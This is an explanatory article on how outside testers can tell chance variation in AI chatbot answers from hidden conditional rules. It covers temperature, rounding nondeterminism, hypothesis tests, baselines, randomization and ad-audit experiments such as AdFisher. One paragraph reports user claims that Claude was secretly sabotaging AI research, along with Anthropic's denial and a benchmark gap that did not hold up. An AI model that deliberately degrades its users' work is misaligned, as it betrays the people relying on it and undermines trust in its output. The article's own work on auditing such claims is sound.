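# Distinguishing random variation from hidden conditional behavior in AI systems

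## What the question is and why one odd answer cannot settle it

People who use an AI system sometimes get two different answers to what looks like the same request. Often the difference is due to chance, because most such systems generate their output partly at random. Occasionally the cause is a hidden rule that makes the system behave differently when the request, or the person sending it, meets some condition. An outsider has a hard time telling which it is, because she can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) or the provider's logs. The methods for probing such a black box come from statistics, software testing and audits of advertising and pricing systems, and they all rely on many answers rather than one.

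### Outputs as a distribution

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, represent a system as a function S that takes an input x and returns a probability distribution rather than a single answer. This output distribution, S(x), gives the probability of every output the system could produce for x. The answer a user sees is one draw from it, and the variation among repeated draws is sampling noise. A system treats inputs x and x′ differently if S(x) and S(x′) differ. A single answer to each input is very weak evidence about whether they do, because either answer could usually have come from either distribution.

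A language model generates text by randomly drawing one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each draw, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score u and converts the scores into probabilities. The scores are first divided by the temperature, τ, so token i gets a probability proportional to exp(u_i/τ). A low temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with four candidate words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The top candidate, "all", has a probability of 44% at temperature 1, 95% at 0.1 and 27% at 10. Since each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next, one different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

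Users often cannot turn this randomness down. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets the temperature to anything but its default. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a similar error from an OpenAI model that accepts only a temperature of 1. Some variation usually remains even at temperature zero.

Chance affects a model's decisions as well as its wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of draws). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got mixed treatment, such as a refusal on some runs and a partial or full answer on others. Some of this came from varying the temperature, but with the temperature held at 1.0 and only five seeds,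 the share was still about 13% to 24%. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Most requests were stable, and the mixed results were concentrated in borderline cases like copyright, which are also the cases people argue about.

### Three explanations for two different answers

One explanation is that the model sampled both answers from the same distribution and they differed by chance. In that case, there is no fault to find. A user can ask again, and a developer can collect several answers and use the majority answer. A provider who dislikes the inconsistency can lower the temperature or train the model to handle borderline requests more consistently.

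An odd answer can also come from something behind the service that has nothing to do with the request, such as the server that handled it, the software version that day, or the experiment group to which the provider had assigned the account. This hidden state has caused at least two public episodes at Anthropic. In August and early September 2025, users reported erratic answers from Claude, and what at first looked like normal variation turned out to be three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, also complained. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks. On March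 26 it shipped a change to save computing time, with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, patchy decline. Asking again helps little in such a case, because someone has to find what changed and undo it. Anthropic had done so for all three changes by April 20.

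The third explanation, and the one people usually have in mind when they post a complaint, is hidden conditional logic. The output distribution depends on some feature of the input, the user or the context, called the trigger, and the provider has not disclosed this. Averaging over more runs will not remove the effect, and there may be no bug to fix, because the system may be working as its designers intended. The remedy is to disclose the condition or remove it, and a regulator may have to require this if the condition depends on something like race. Hidden conditional logic can also be unintentional. The Claude Code bug of March 26 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a repeatable condition on the context that nobody had meant to create.

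Hidden state can look like chance or like a rule about the user, depending on how the provider assigns it. Suppose a service has two servers, one of which refuses a certain request 10% of the time and the other 50%. If each call goes to a random server, an outsider sees a 30% refusal rate, and counting refusals will never reveal that there are two servers. If each account stays on one server, one user may be refused 10% of the time and her colleague 50%, day after day, and the difference looks like a judgment about who they are. The dispute over Instacart's grocery prices was similar. Shoppers saw different prices for the same item, and the question was whether random assignment or personal data explained the difference.

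### What a contrasting pair is worth

Suppose a chatbot randomly refuses a certain kind of request 30% of the time, and two people send it the same request. The chance that it refuses the first person and answers the second is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, and the reverse is equally likely, so the two people get different treatment 42% of the time. For a refusal rate p, the figure is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half and is still 18% when the chatbot refuses only one request in ten.

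The arithmetic stays the same if the two requests differ only in which politician they name, A or B, and the name has no effect on the answer. In 21% of attempts, the chatbot refuses the request about A and fulfills the one about B. A user who already suspected bias against A then has a pair of screenshots that seems to prove it. People don't post the pairs in which both requests get the same result. If ten users each try this once, the chance that at least one gets the suspicious pair is 1 − 0.79^10, or about 90%.

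A person who planned the comparison in advance and ran it once has only slightly stronger evidence. Even a rule that always refuses A and never refuses B would produce this result only about 4.8 times (1/0.21) as often as chance does. That is enough to justify running the test again, but not to accuse anyone.

The best-known pair of this kind dates from the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot declined to write a poem about the positive attributes of Donald Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden. The tweet that showed this drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and conservative critics alleged that OpenAI's staff had deliberately installed guardrails of this sort. Semafor also reported a denial that OpenAI had ever created a rule, or done any training, designed to avoid the subject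 of Trump.

Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a retest in mid-April 2023, in which ChatGPT again refused to write the Trump poem and wrote the Biden one. In early May it wrote the Trump poem too. The April result deserves some weight because the comparison was fixed before anyone saw the answers. But if ChatGPT randomly refused each poem 30% of the time, a single retest would still give that result about one time in five. The May result is equally consistent with chance, an update to the model between the tests, or the removal of a rule. Chance was a real possibility because, in the same set of tests, Brookings found that the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT sometimes replied "Support" and sometimes "Not support" to the same statement about prosecuting shoplifters.

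### The same example with enough runs

A better test is to send each version of the request many times and compare the refusal rates. Suppose the experiment has two arms, 100 runs with politician A and 100 with politician B, and the chatbot refuses 50 times in arm A and 30 times in arm B.

The null hypothesis is that the name makes no difference, so both arms draw from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed 20 refusals, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is roughly 0.005, so chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 200 repetitions of the whole experiment. The probability that the null hypothesis is true, which people often confuse with the p-value, also depends on how plausible a rule about politicians was before the test.

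Before starting, the tester has to decide how small a p-value must be for her to report a difference. The usual threshold is 0.05. At that threshold, a chatbot with no rule will still produce a false positive in about 5% of experiments. The tester can also miss a rule that exists. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true refusal rates are 50% and 30%, 100 runs per arm give a power of about 80%, while ten runs per arm will detect the difference at most one time in eight.

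In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models and found that they routinely sampled several outputs, often five to ten, to get a feel for what a prompt does. One had recruited two people to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. Ordinary users typically see one output, and Reif and colleagues cite earlier work in which people dropped a promising prompt after one failure or stopped testing after one success.

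The effect size is how big the difference is, in this case 20 percentage points. It is separate from the p-value. With 10,000 runs per arm, refusal rates of 32% and 30% give a p-value of about 0.002. That is smaller than the p-value above, even though hardly any user would notice the gap.

A confidence interval puts a range around the effect size. If a tester sees 50 refusals against 30 in 100 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 33 points. Intervals built this way will contain the true gap in about 95% of her experiments. She can therefore be fairly sure that there is a gap, but not whether it is small or large. If she had seen 5 refusals against 3 in ten runs each, the gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about −22 to +62, and the data would also be compatible with a bias in the opposite direction.

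A large p-value does not show that a system is free of hidden conditional behavior. Rauba and colleagues note that when their own test fails to reject the null hypothesis, it means only that the test detected no shift on the chosen measure, and the two distributions may still differ in some other respect. A small p-value, in turn, does not show that the choice of politician caused the difference. If all the runs about A were sent before a software update and all the runs about B after it, the update could have changed the refusal rate.

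### Who asks, and what a wrong answer costs

Users are the most vocal in asking whether an AI system's odd answers are random or a sign of hidden behavior. In late November 2026, several posted screenshots as evidence that Claude was sabotaging their AI research. Anthropic denied training it to do so, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). An early benchmark showed a quality gap, but in a larger run the gap shrank and the researchers could not establish it statistically, according to *Claude正暗中搞砸用户的工作？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

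Auditors and regulators ask the same question about systems that price, screen or advise. Rauba and colleagues offer their method to both groups, and mention the worry that small differences in grammar might lead to very different treatment plans for patients with nearly identical health records. Safety evaluators, who test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, have long graded models on one answer per request. For one model Larsen tested, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time when the temperature varied, so about one request in thirteen got the wrong grade.

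A false positive can lead to people being publicly accused of sabotage or discrimination they did not commit, and it sends engineers looking for a rule that does not exist. Missing a real effect also does harm. Anthropic began looking into the Claude Code complaints in early March 2026. At first, it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback and could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its tests. Some customers worked with a degraded tool well into April. Something similar had happened the year before. In the postmortem that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic concedes that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

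How much evidence is enough depends on who is asking. A user deciding whether to switch tools can accept a fair number of false alarms, since switching is easy, but a regulator about to fine a company cannot. For a safety evaluator, missing a harmful behavior is usually the more dangerous error. A model that complies with a harmful request 5% of the time will pass a single-run test 95% of the time, yet a person who sends the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer at least once.

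## Measuring how much a system varies when nothing is changed

Before testing whether a chatbot's refusal rate changes when a request names politician A rather than B, a tester needs to know how much the rate varies when she changes nothing. She can measure this with a same-input comparison, in which she sends the same request many times, divides the runs into two groups and records the difference between their refusal rates. Since the inputs were the same, any difference comes from ordinary variation. A difference between A and B is interesting only if it is clearly larger than this.

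For a chatbot that refuses 30% of the time at random, she could calculate in advance how large a gap to expect. With 100 runs per group, the gap between the two refusal rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 6.5 percentage points, so roughly 95% of same-input comparisons will show a gap under 13 points. But this formula assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to end in refusal, which is often untrue of real services. If she repeats the same-input comparison several times and keeps seeing gaps of 20 points, something besides sampling noise is affecting the output. The 20-point gap in the earlier example would then be very weak evidence that the chatbot treats A and B differently.

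### Ad churn

Auditors of online advertising needed such a baseline early on, because the ads on a web page change from one load to the next regardless of who is viewing it. In *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, Guha, Cheng and Francis proposed measures that could cope with this noise. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Guha, Cheng and Francis set up three browsers, two with the same profile and one with a different profile. Each browser reloaded pages repeatedly while the researchers counted how often each ad appeared. They then scored the similarity of two browsers' ads from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The difference between the ads shown to the two identical profiles was the "ad churn", and the researchers attributed a difference to the profile only if the third browser's ads differed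 by much more than that. They found that a profile of a gay man drew many more ads for nursing schools, a connection that someone reading the ads for obvious themes would probably have missed.

The design is weak because it measures the ordinary variation between identical browsers only once. If the two identical browsers happen to get unusually similar ads, an ordinary difference in the third will look large. A permutation test reshuffles the labels to see how often chance gives a difference at least as large as the observed one. Tschantz and colleagues calculate that with three browsers, the test's p-value can never be below 1/6. Using several browsers per profile would fix this.

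*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) applied the same logic to Google and Bing. Identical searches can return different results because the search index has just changed, two data centers hold slightly different copies of it, or the company is experimenting on some users. The researchers created accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as profile details, browser or search history. Only being logged in and the user's IP address, which reveals their rough location, produced differences above the baseline noise.

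A baseline is useful only if it includes the same sources of variation as the comparison it is used for. If a tester wants to know whether a service treats two colleagues differently, ten minutes of runs from one account will understate the normal variation, because they leave out any differences between the servers or experiment groups behind the two accounts. A better baseline would come from several accounts with matching profiles, with runs spread over the same hours as the real test.

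### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

At temperature zero a model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same output. The outputs of hosted models still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to rounding.

Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

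A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce every token. The programs that do this on a graphics chip, called kernels, share the work among the chip's many cores. The order of addition changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the rounding. Batch size follows server load, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A popular explanation for the variation was that the order depends on which core finishes first, but when the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit.

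The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

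The variation vanished when the company removed the supposed cause, which is strong evidence for the explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) repeats the explanation and builds the fix into SGLang, a program for serving models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips also change the answers. It also shows that in models that reason at length, a small rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of thought and the final answer.

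Rounding errors are tiny, so at temperature zero they can change a token only when the top two candidates have almost the same score. A request on the border between refusal and compliance may well be such a case. A few repeats may not reveal this. Ten runs of the Feynman prompt would have missed the "New York City" branch 92% of the time. A tester who sees ten identical refusals for A and one answer for B, all at temperature zero, therefore can't conclude that the system is following a rule.

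An outside tester cannot install the fix, and providers have a reason not to, because it slows the model down. In the company's speed test, a job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Testers usually have to accept this noise and measure it, as they do when they check a service against a trusted copy of its model.

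### Variation within prompts and between them

Most tests use many prompts rather than one, and the results then vary for two reasons: the system may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and some prompts draw more refusals than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. If A is the result of a run (1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer), x is the prompt and ε is the randomness in the model's output, then

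Var(A) = E_x[Var_ε(A)] + Var_x(E_ε[A]).

The first term is the variance within prompts, averaged over all of them. The second is the variance between the prompts' own average results.

The variance of a yes-or-no result with probability p is p(1 − p). If a system refuses each prompt 30% of the time, the variance within each prompt is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and there is no variance between prompts. A second system refuses half its prompts 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. It also refuses 30% overall, so its total variance is also 0.21, but its variance within prompts is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The other 0.04 is variance between prompts, because each half's refusal rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, and 0.2² = 0.04.

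If a tester runs each prompt once, she sees 30% refusals from either system, so she cannot tell them apart however many prompts she uses. If she runs each prompt twice, the two runs will disagree 42% of the time in the first system and 34% in the second. With 200 prompts, she should see about 84 disagreements in the first and about 68 in the second. With more runs per prompt, she could also tell which prompts belong to which half and look for what the frequently refused ones have in common.

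If she runs each prompt five times and compares the refusal rates, they will vary even in the first system, where every prompt has the same true rate. Some prompts will get no refusals out of five and others three. The variance of these observed rates is 0.21/5 = 0.042, which she could easily mistake for real variance between prompts, since the true figure in the second system is 0.04. To estimate the true variance between prompts, she has to subtract the within-prompt variance divided by the number of runs. In the second system, the observed rates would have a variance of 0.04 + 0.17/5 = 0.074, and subtracting 0.034 gives the true value of 0.04.

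The same approach can separate more than two sources of variation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread across ten repeated runs of each question, across 30 wordings of it, and between models. If a model refuses a question nearly every time, there are too few answers to compare, and a careless calculation would report zero variation. The study therefore marks the variation as undefined when fewer than two of the ten runs give a valid answer.

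### Why 250 runs may count as 114

Variation between prompts also means that two runs of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Their correlation, ρ, is the between-prompt share of the total variance, which for the second system is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. The same calculation works for runs that share a task, an account or a day. The second run from such a group gives the tester less new information than the first, because she could partly have predicted its result from the first.

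Survey statisticians correct for correlation within groups of runs with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose a tester runs 50 tasks five times each and the correlation within a task is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 250 runs carry as much information about the average as 250/2.2, or about 114, independent runs. Adding runs of the same tasks helps less and less. Even an unlimited number of runs of these 50 tasks would carry no more information about the average than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent runs.

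Ignoring the correlation raises the false positive rate. If this tester gives 50 tasks to arm A and 50 different tasks to arm B, and analyzes all the runs as independent, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% will have an actual rate of about 19%.

Tschantz and colleagues saw a much worse case in their ad experiments. In each of 20 experiments, they compared two groups of five browsers that had all done the same thing, so any significant difference was a false positive. They expected about one, and got exactly one from each permutation test that treated the browser as the unit. A chi-squared test, which treated each of the 40 to 50 ads per browser as independent, gave 12. That false positive rate corresponds to a design effect of around 14, although 20 experiments are too few to estimate it precisely. In a separate experiment, a browser would get one set of ads for a while and then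 switch to another, as if Google were moving users between pools, which suggests why ads shown to the same browser were correlated.

The penalty is much smaller if both arms use the same tasks, because the tester can compare the arms task by task, and a task that draws refusals in both will not create a gap between them. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. When only the overall scores are compared, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging several runs of each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang finds that most of the remaining noise in such paired comparisons usually comes from variation between runs of the same question, which repeated runs can reduce. Repeating the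 same 50 tasks is therefore often a good way to learn whether two arms differ on those tasks, even though it is a poor way to estimate the average refusal rate over all tasks.

### Hours and days as groups

Time is an easily overlooked source of correlation between runs. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, for a total of 6,930 runs. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 and averaged each set of ten. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance of these averages and moved the expected score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. The researchers suggest that providers may reduce quality when their servers are busy, but they did not test this. They found no peak at exactly 24 hours, which they explain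 by a daily rhythm that changes over the week. However, one of the cycles they found was at 30.9 hours, some way from the 28 hours that this explanation predicts.

Going by their reported sizes, cycles like these make up about 1% of the variance between individual answers, so they hardly matter for a single run. But even a correlation of 0.01 matters when a tester sends many runs at once. If she sends 100 runs for arm A in one sitting and 100 for arm B in another, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, so each arm gives only as much information as about 50 independent runs.

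Not every service shows such effects. *Agents of Discovery* ran one task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Response times were shorter at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed fairly stable. However, five days of one task could easily miss a small cycle.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave the leading models a set of about 100 everyday tests once a day from August 17 to 31, 2026. Scores varied enough from day to day to change the rankings, and the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, repeatedly traded places. One run a day isn't enough to distinguish a change in the model from sampling noise. For a model that gets 80% of 100 tests right, sampling noise alone could give the daily score a standard deviation of up to 4 points, depending on how many of the tests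 the model answers inconsistently. A second run each day would resolve much of this uncertainty. If two runs on the same day differ as much as runs on different days, the day has no visible effect.

### Checking for drift and shuffling the order

A system can also change during a test, so the tester should number her runs in the order she sent them and check whether the results depend on that order. Before collecting the data for *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) planned to regress the measured outcome on the order in which the model generated the texts, adjusting for temperature. A slope clearly different from zero is a sign of drift.

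A straight-line fit will miss a rise followed by a fall. Tschisgale and Wulff found no significant linear trend over their three months, despite the cycles in their data. It therefore also helps to plot the refusal rate in blocks of, say, 20 runs and check whether neighboring runs agree more often than distant ones. A plot can also reveal a sudden jump. In a July 2026 trial, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol had got worse within days, and on July 29 OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release.

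Drift distorts a comparison most when the tester runs one arm after the other. Suppose a chatbot's refusal rate climbs steadily from 20% to 40% over a session of 200 runs, for reasons unrelated to the request. If the first 100 runs are about politician A and the last 100 about politician B, the expected refusal rates are 25% and 35%, and the chatbot seems biased against B. Shuffling the order, a simple form of random assignment, gives both arms an expected rate of 30%. Chance could still put more of the A runs early, so it is safer to shuffle within small blocks, such as blocks of two A runs and two B runs.

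Strict alternation (A, B, A, B) would also spread a slow drift almost evenly between A and B, but every B run would come right after an A run, and one request can affect the next. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google from a Boston address for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included the chain's stores in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. This carry-over effect disappeared when the searches were more than about ten minutes apart. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations create the same problem, so each run should start in a fresh session with memory turned off.

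Runs sent at the same time can also interfere with each other. In all four of their trials, Tschantz and colleagues found that a browser collecting ads alone received a wider variety than one running beside seven others. In the first trial, the counts were 37 different ads and 25. Shuffling does not prevent this interference, but if the tester runs the same number of sessions side by side in the baseline and the real test, the variation she measures in the baseline will at least include it.

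## Designing a comparison in which only one thing differs

Suppose a tester swaps one politician's name for another, and a chatbot's refusal rate changes by more than its ordinary variation. She can attribute the change to the name only if nothing else differed systematically between the two sets of trials. Tschantz and colleagues worked out what such a comparison can prove, and their argument explains most of the precautions a careful tester takes.

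### Noninterference

The argument starts from noninterference, a property that the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer defined for systems that must keep secrets. The definition divides the inputs into a high part, H, which should have no influence, and a low part, L, which may have some, and it divides the outputs in the same way. A system has noninterference from H to L if changing only the high inputs never changes the low outputs. For the chatbot, H is the politician's name, L is the rest of the request, and the low output is whether the chatbot refuses. The low output can't be the full text of the answer, because a poem about A will differ from a poem about B even if the chatbot treats them alike.

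In symbols, let i be a sequence of inputs and i↓L what remains after deleting the high part. Let Q(i) be the system's output distribution for that sequence, and Q(i)↓L the distribution of the low outputs alone. Noninterference means that for every pair of sequences i₁ and i₂,

if i₁↓L = i₂↓L, then Q(i₁)↓L = Q(i₂)↓L.

The definition covers whole sequences of inputs because many systems remember earlier ones. A system with hidden conditional logic violates it because two input histories that differ only in the trigger produce different output distributions.

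Tschantz and colleagues prove that an outsider can never be certain whether a system has this property. Suppose a tester sees 50 refusals in 100 runs for A and 30 in 100 for B, and concludes that the name matters. A system that ignores its inputs and plays back those same 200 results from a script would lead her to the same conclusion, which would be false. If she instead concludes that the name doesn't matter, she could also be wrong, because a system could behave identically throughout her test but would have behaved differently on an input she never sent. She can't look inside the system, or rewind it and send the other name in exactly the same situation.

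The script is an implausible explanation, and randomizing the names helps show why. If the tester tosses a coin before each run to decide which name to send, a script that ignores the names can produce a gap only by chance. She can't rule that out with certainty, but she can calculate a p-value, the probability that such a script would produce a gap at least as large as the one she observed.

### Information flow as cause and effect

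The main theorem of Tschantz and colleagues is that information flows from H to L exactly when, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of an effect, in which X has an effect on Y, with other factors Z held at z, if setting X to some value x₁ gives Y a different probability distribution from setting X to another value x₂. Detecting a hidden condition is therefore a causal experiment, and the experimental methods used in medicine and agriculture apply to it.

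In a collection of users' screenshots, people who ask about A may also phrase their requests differently or ask at other times of day, and either could explain a difference in refusals. An experimenter sets the name herself, so it doesn't depend on these habits.

Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a scientist who gives a drug to ten of 20 mice. All ten die within a week, while the other ten live. She can't observe what would have happened to the treated mice without the drug, so they may have been going to die anyway. But if she picked them at random, and ten of the 20 were going to die regardless, the chance of picking exactly those ten was 1 in 184,756. Similarly, each run of a chatbot can receive only one of the two names, so a tester can't observe what that run would have produced with the other.

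The theorem applies to the whole system under test. Google's ads depend on what advertisers do, so an experiment on them tests Google and its advertisers together. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web may treat two politicians differently because the search engine returns different pages about them.

### What each precaution prevents

Random assignment prevents the arms from differing in ways the tester has not thought of. In a 2013 study that Tschantz and colleagues review, Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for characteristically black first names brought up more ads suggesting an arrest record than searches for characteristically white ones. The searches took about a month, and she did not describe how she allocated the names, so changes in the ads over that time could in principle have produced the gap. Tschantz and colleagues saw no particular reason to think they had,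 but shuffling the names within small blocks of time would have ruled out this explanation.

Randomization doesn't help with differences that always accompany the treatment. If the scientist handles the treated mice more to give them the drug, the handling could be what kills them. Likewise, if the request about A is a curt command and the request about B a polite question, the tester can't tell whether the chatbot responded to the name or the tone. She should write one template and fill in the two names. Even then, changing a single word can shift a model's output when the model has no rule about that word, so testers also try neutral edits.

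Fresh sessions keep one run from influencing the next, but they can hide a condition that depends on a user's history. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit the 100 most popular websites for women and another the 100 most popular for men. Google's settings page showed no inferred gender for either until more than 30 hours had passed. A few minutes of browsing in new browsers would have found nothing. If the suspected trigger is something the system learns over time, the tester has to start both arms from equally fresh accounts and build up the relevant history as part of the treatment.

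She should also decide in advance which outcome counts. If she compares the arms on ten independent measures, such as refusals, length and tone, and the name affects none of them, the chance that at least one passes the 0.05 threshold is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They registered their hypotheses and froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates. One hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model's rates, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The forecasts were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor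 of at least 1.5. Without the registered hypothesis, it would have been easy to report only this more favorable result.

Graders should not know which arm an answer came from. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers in each arm are borderline, and a grader who expects bias against A counts 15 of them as refusals in arm A but only five in arm B. That alone creates a gap of ten percentage points. If answers mention the politician, the tester should also replace both names with the same neutral phrase before grading. These precautions apply equally when a language model does the grading.

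To test a complaint that a system does worse work for some people, the tester needs to measure quality and effort separately. Quality is how good the result is, such as the share of checks that a program passes. Effort is how much the system did to produce it, such as the number of tokens it generated or files it opened. If a model does half as much work on easy tasks and still gets them right, quality scores won't show the change. Measuring only length isn't enough either, because a short answer may be concise rather than careless. Response time is a poor measure of effort because it also depends on how busy the servers are.

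### Runs that affect each other

Statisticians use "interference" in a different sense, for cases where the treatment of one unit affects the result of another. A unit here is whatever the tester assigns to an arm, such as a session, a browser or an account. Many standard methods assume no such interference, but this is hard to guarantee online. A service may treat several accounts at one address as a single household, and sessions on one account may share a history. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015), all the simulated users drew on the same pool of ads and the same advertisers' budgets, so showing an ad to one browser could affect which ads were left for the next.

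To solve this, the researchers ran the browsers in successive blocks of ten, the most their equipment could handle at once, with typically 100 blocks per experiment. In each block, they randomly assigned the browsers to the two arms, and all ten finished the treatment before any began to collect ads. The permutation test then reshuffled the labels only within blocks, so it never compared a browser from one day with a browser from another. A block of ten can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value from one block is about 0.004. Ten blocks can be divided in about 10²⁴ ways, which allows much smaller p-values.

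Blocks expose both arms to the same crowding, although the browsers can still affect each other. If the treatment has no effect, it is arbitrary which five of the ten browsers carry which label, even if they affect each other, so the permutation test remains valid. The size of a real effect is less certain. If the ads shown to arm A use up a budget that would otherwise have paid for ads in arm B, the experiment will show a larger gap than ordinary users would see.

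### AdFisher

Datta and colleagues built these precautions into a program called AdFisher and used it to study Google's Ad Settings, a page where users could see and edit what Google had inferred about them. AdFisher opened Firefox browsers with no history or cookies, all on one machine so they shared a location and an IP address. It applied a treatment, such as setting the gender or visiting a list of websites. Each browser then loaded a news site, usually the Times of India, ten times and recorded the five text ads on each page.

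The researchers did not want to guess in advance how the ads would differ, so AdFisher trained a classifier, a program that predicted a browser's arm from its ads. It trained the classifier on 90% of the browsers and used its accuracy on the rest as the test statistic. That accuracy should be about 50% if the arms received the same kinds of ads. The classifier could search the training data for any pattern, because only its accuracy on the remaining browsers counted in the test.

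In the best-known experiment, from May 2014, AdFisher set the gender to female in 500 browsers and male in 500, and sent all of them to the top 100 employment websites. The classifier identified the gender of 93% of the test browsers. The most telling ads came from a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000, which appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. Four related experiments found no significant difference:

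| Ads from | Websites visited first | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times of India, May | Employment | 93% | 0.000005 |
| Times of India, May | None | 48% | 0.77 |
| Times of India, July | Employment | 55% | 0.20 |
| Times of India, July | Employment and ten popular US sites | 56% | 0.14 |
| The Guardian, July | Employment | 57% | 0.12 |

The May result remains highly significant after correction for the five attempts (p below 0.00005), but it rests largely on two ads from one company. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, these ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 appearances were in male browsers, but Datta and colleagues considered the number too small to establish significance. The choice of outcome may partly explain the lack of significance, because the classifier had to sort all the test browsers and most of them never saw the ads. The 48 appearances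 were spread over 15 browsers, and if gender had made no difference, the chance that all 15 would be male was less than 1 in 30,000. A test of these ads alone, chosen in advance because of the May result, would probably have confirmed the pattern.

The findings on Ad Settings were more robust. After 500 browsers visited websites about substance abuse, their settings pages listed no interests. Yet they received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation center called Watershed, 16% of all their ads, while the control group received none. The classifier was 81% accurate, and three variations of the experiment in July also gave significant results. Browsers that had visited disability websites received 1,076 ads for mobility equipment, while the control group received none, and the interests listed on their settings pages were not directly about disability. Similar experiments on infertility, mental disorders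 and adult websites were inconclusive.

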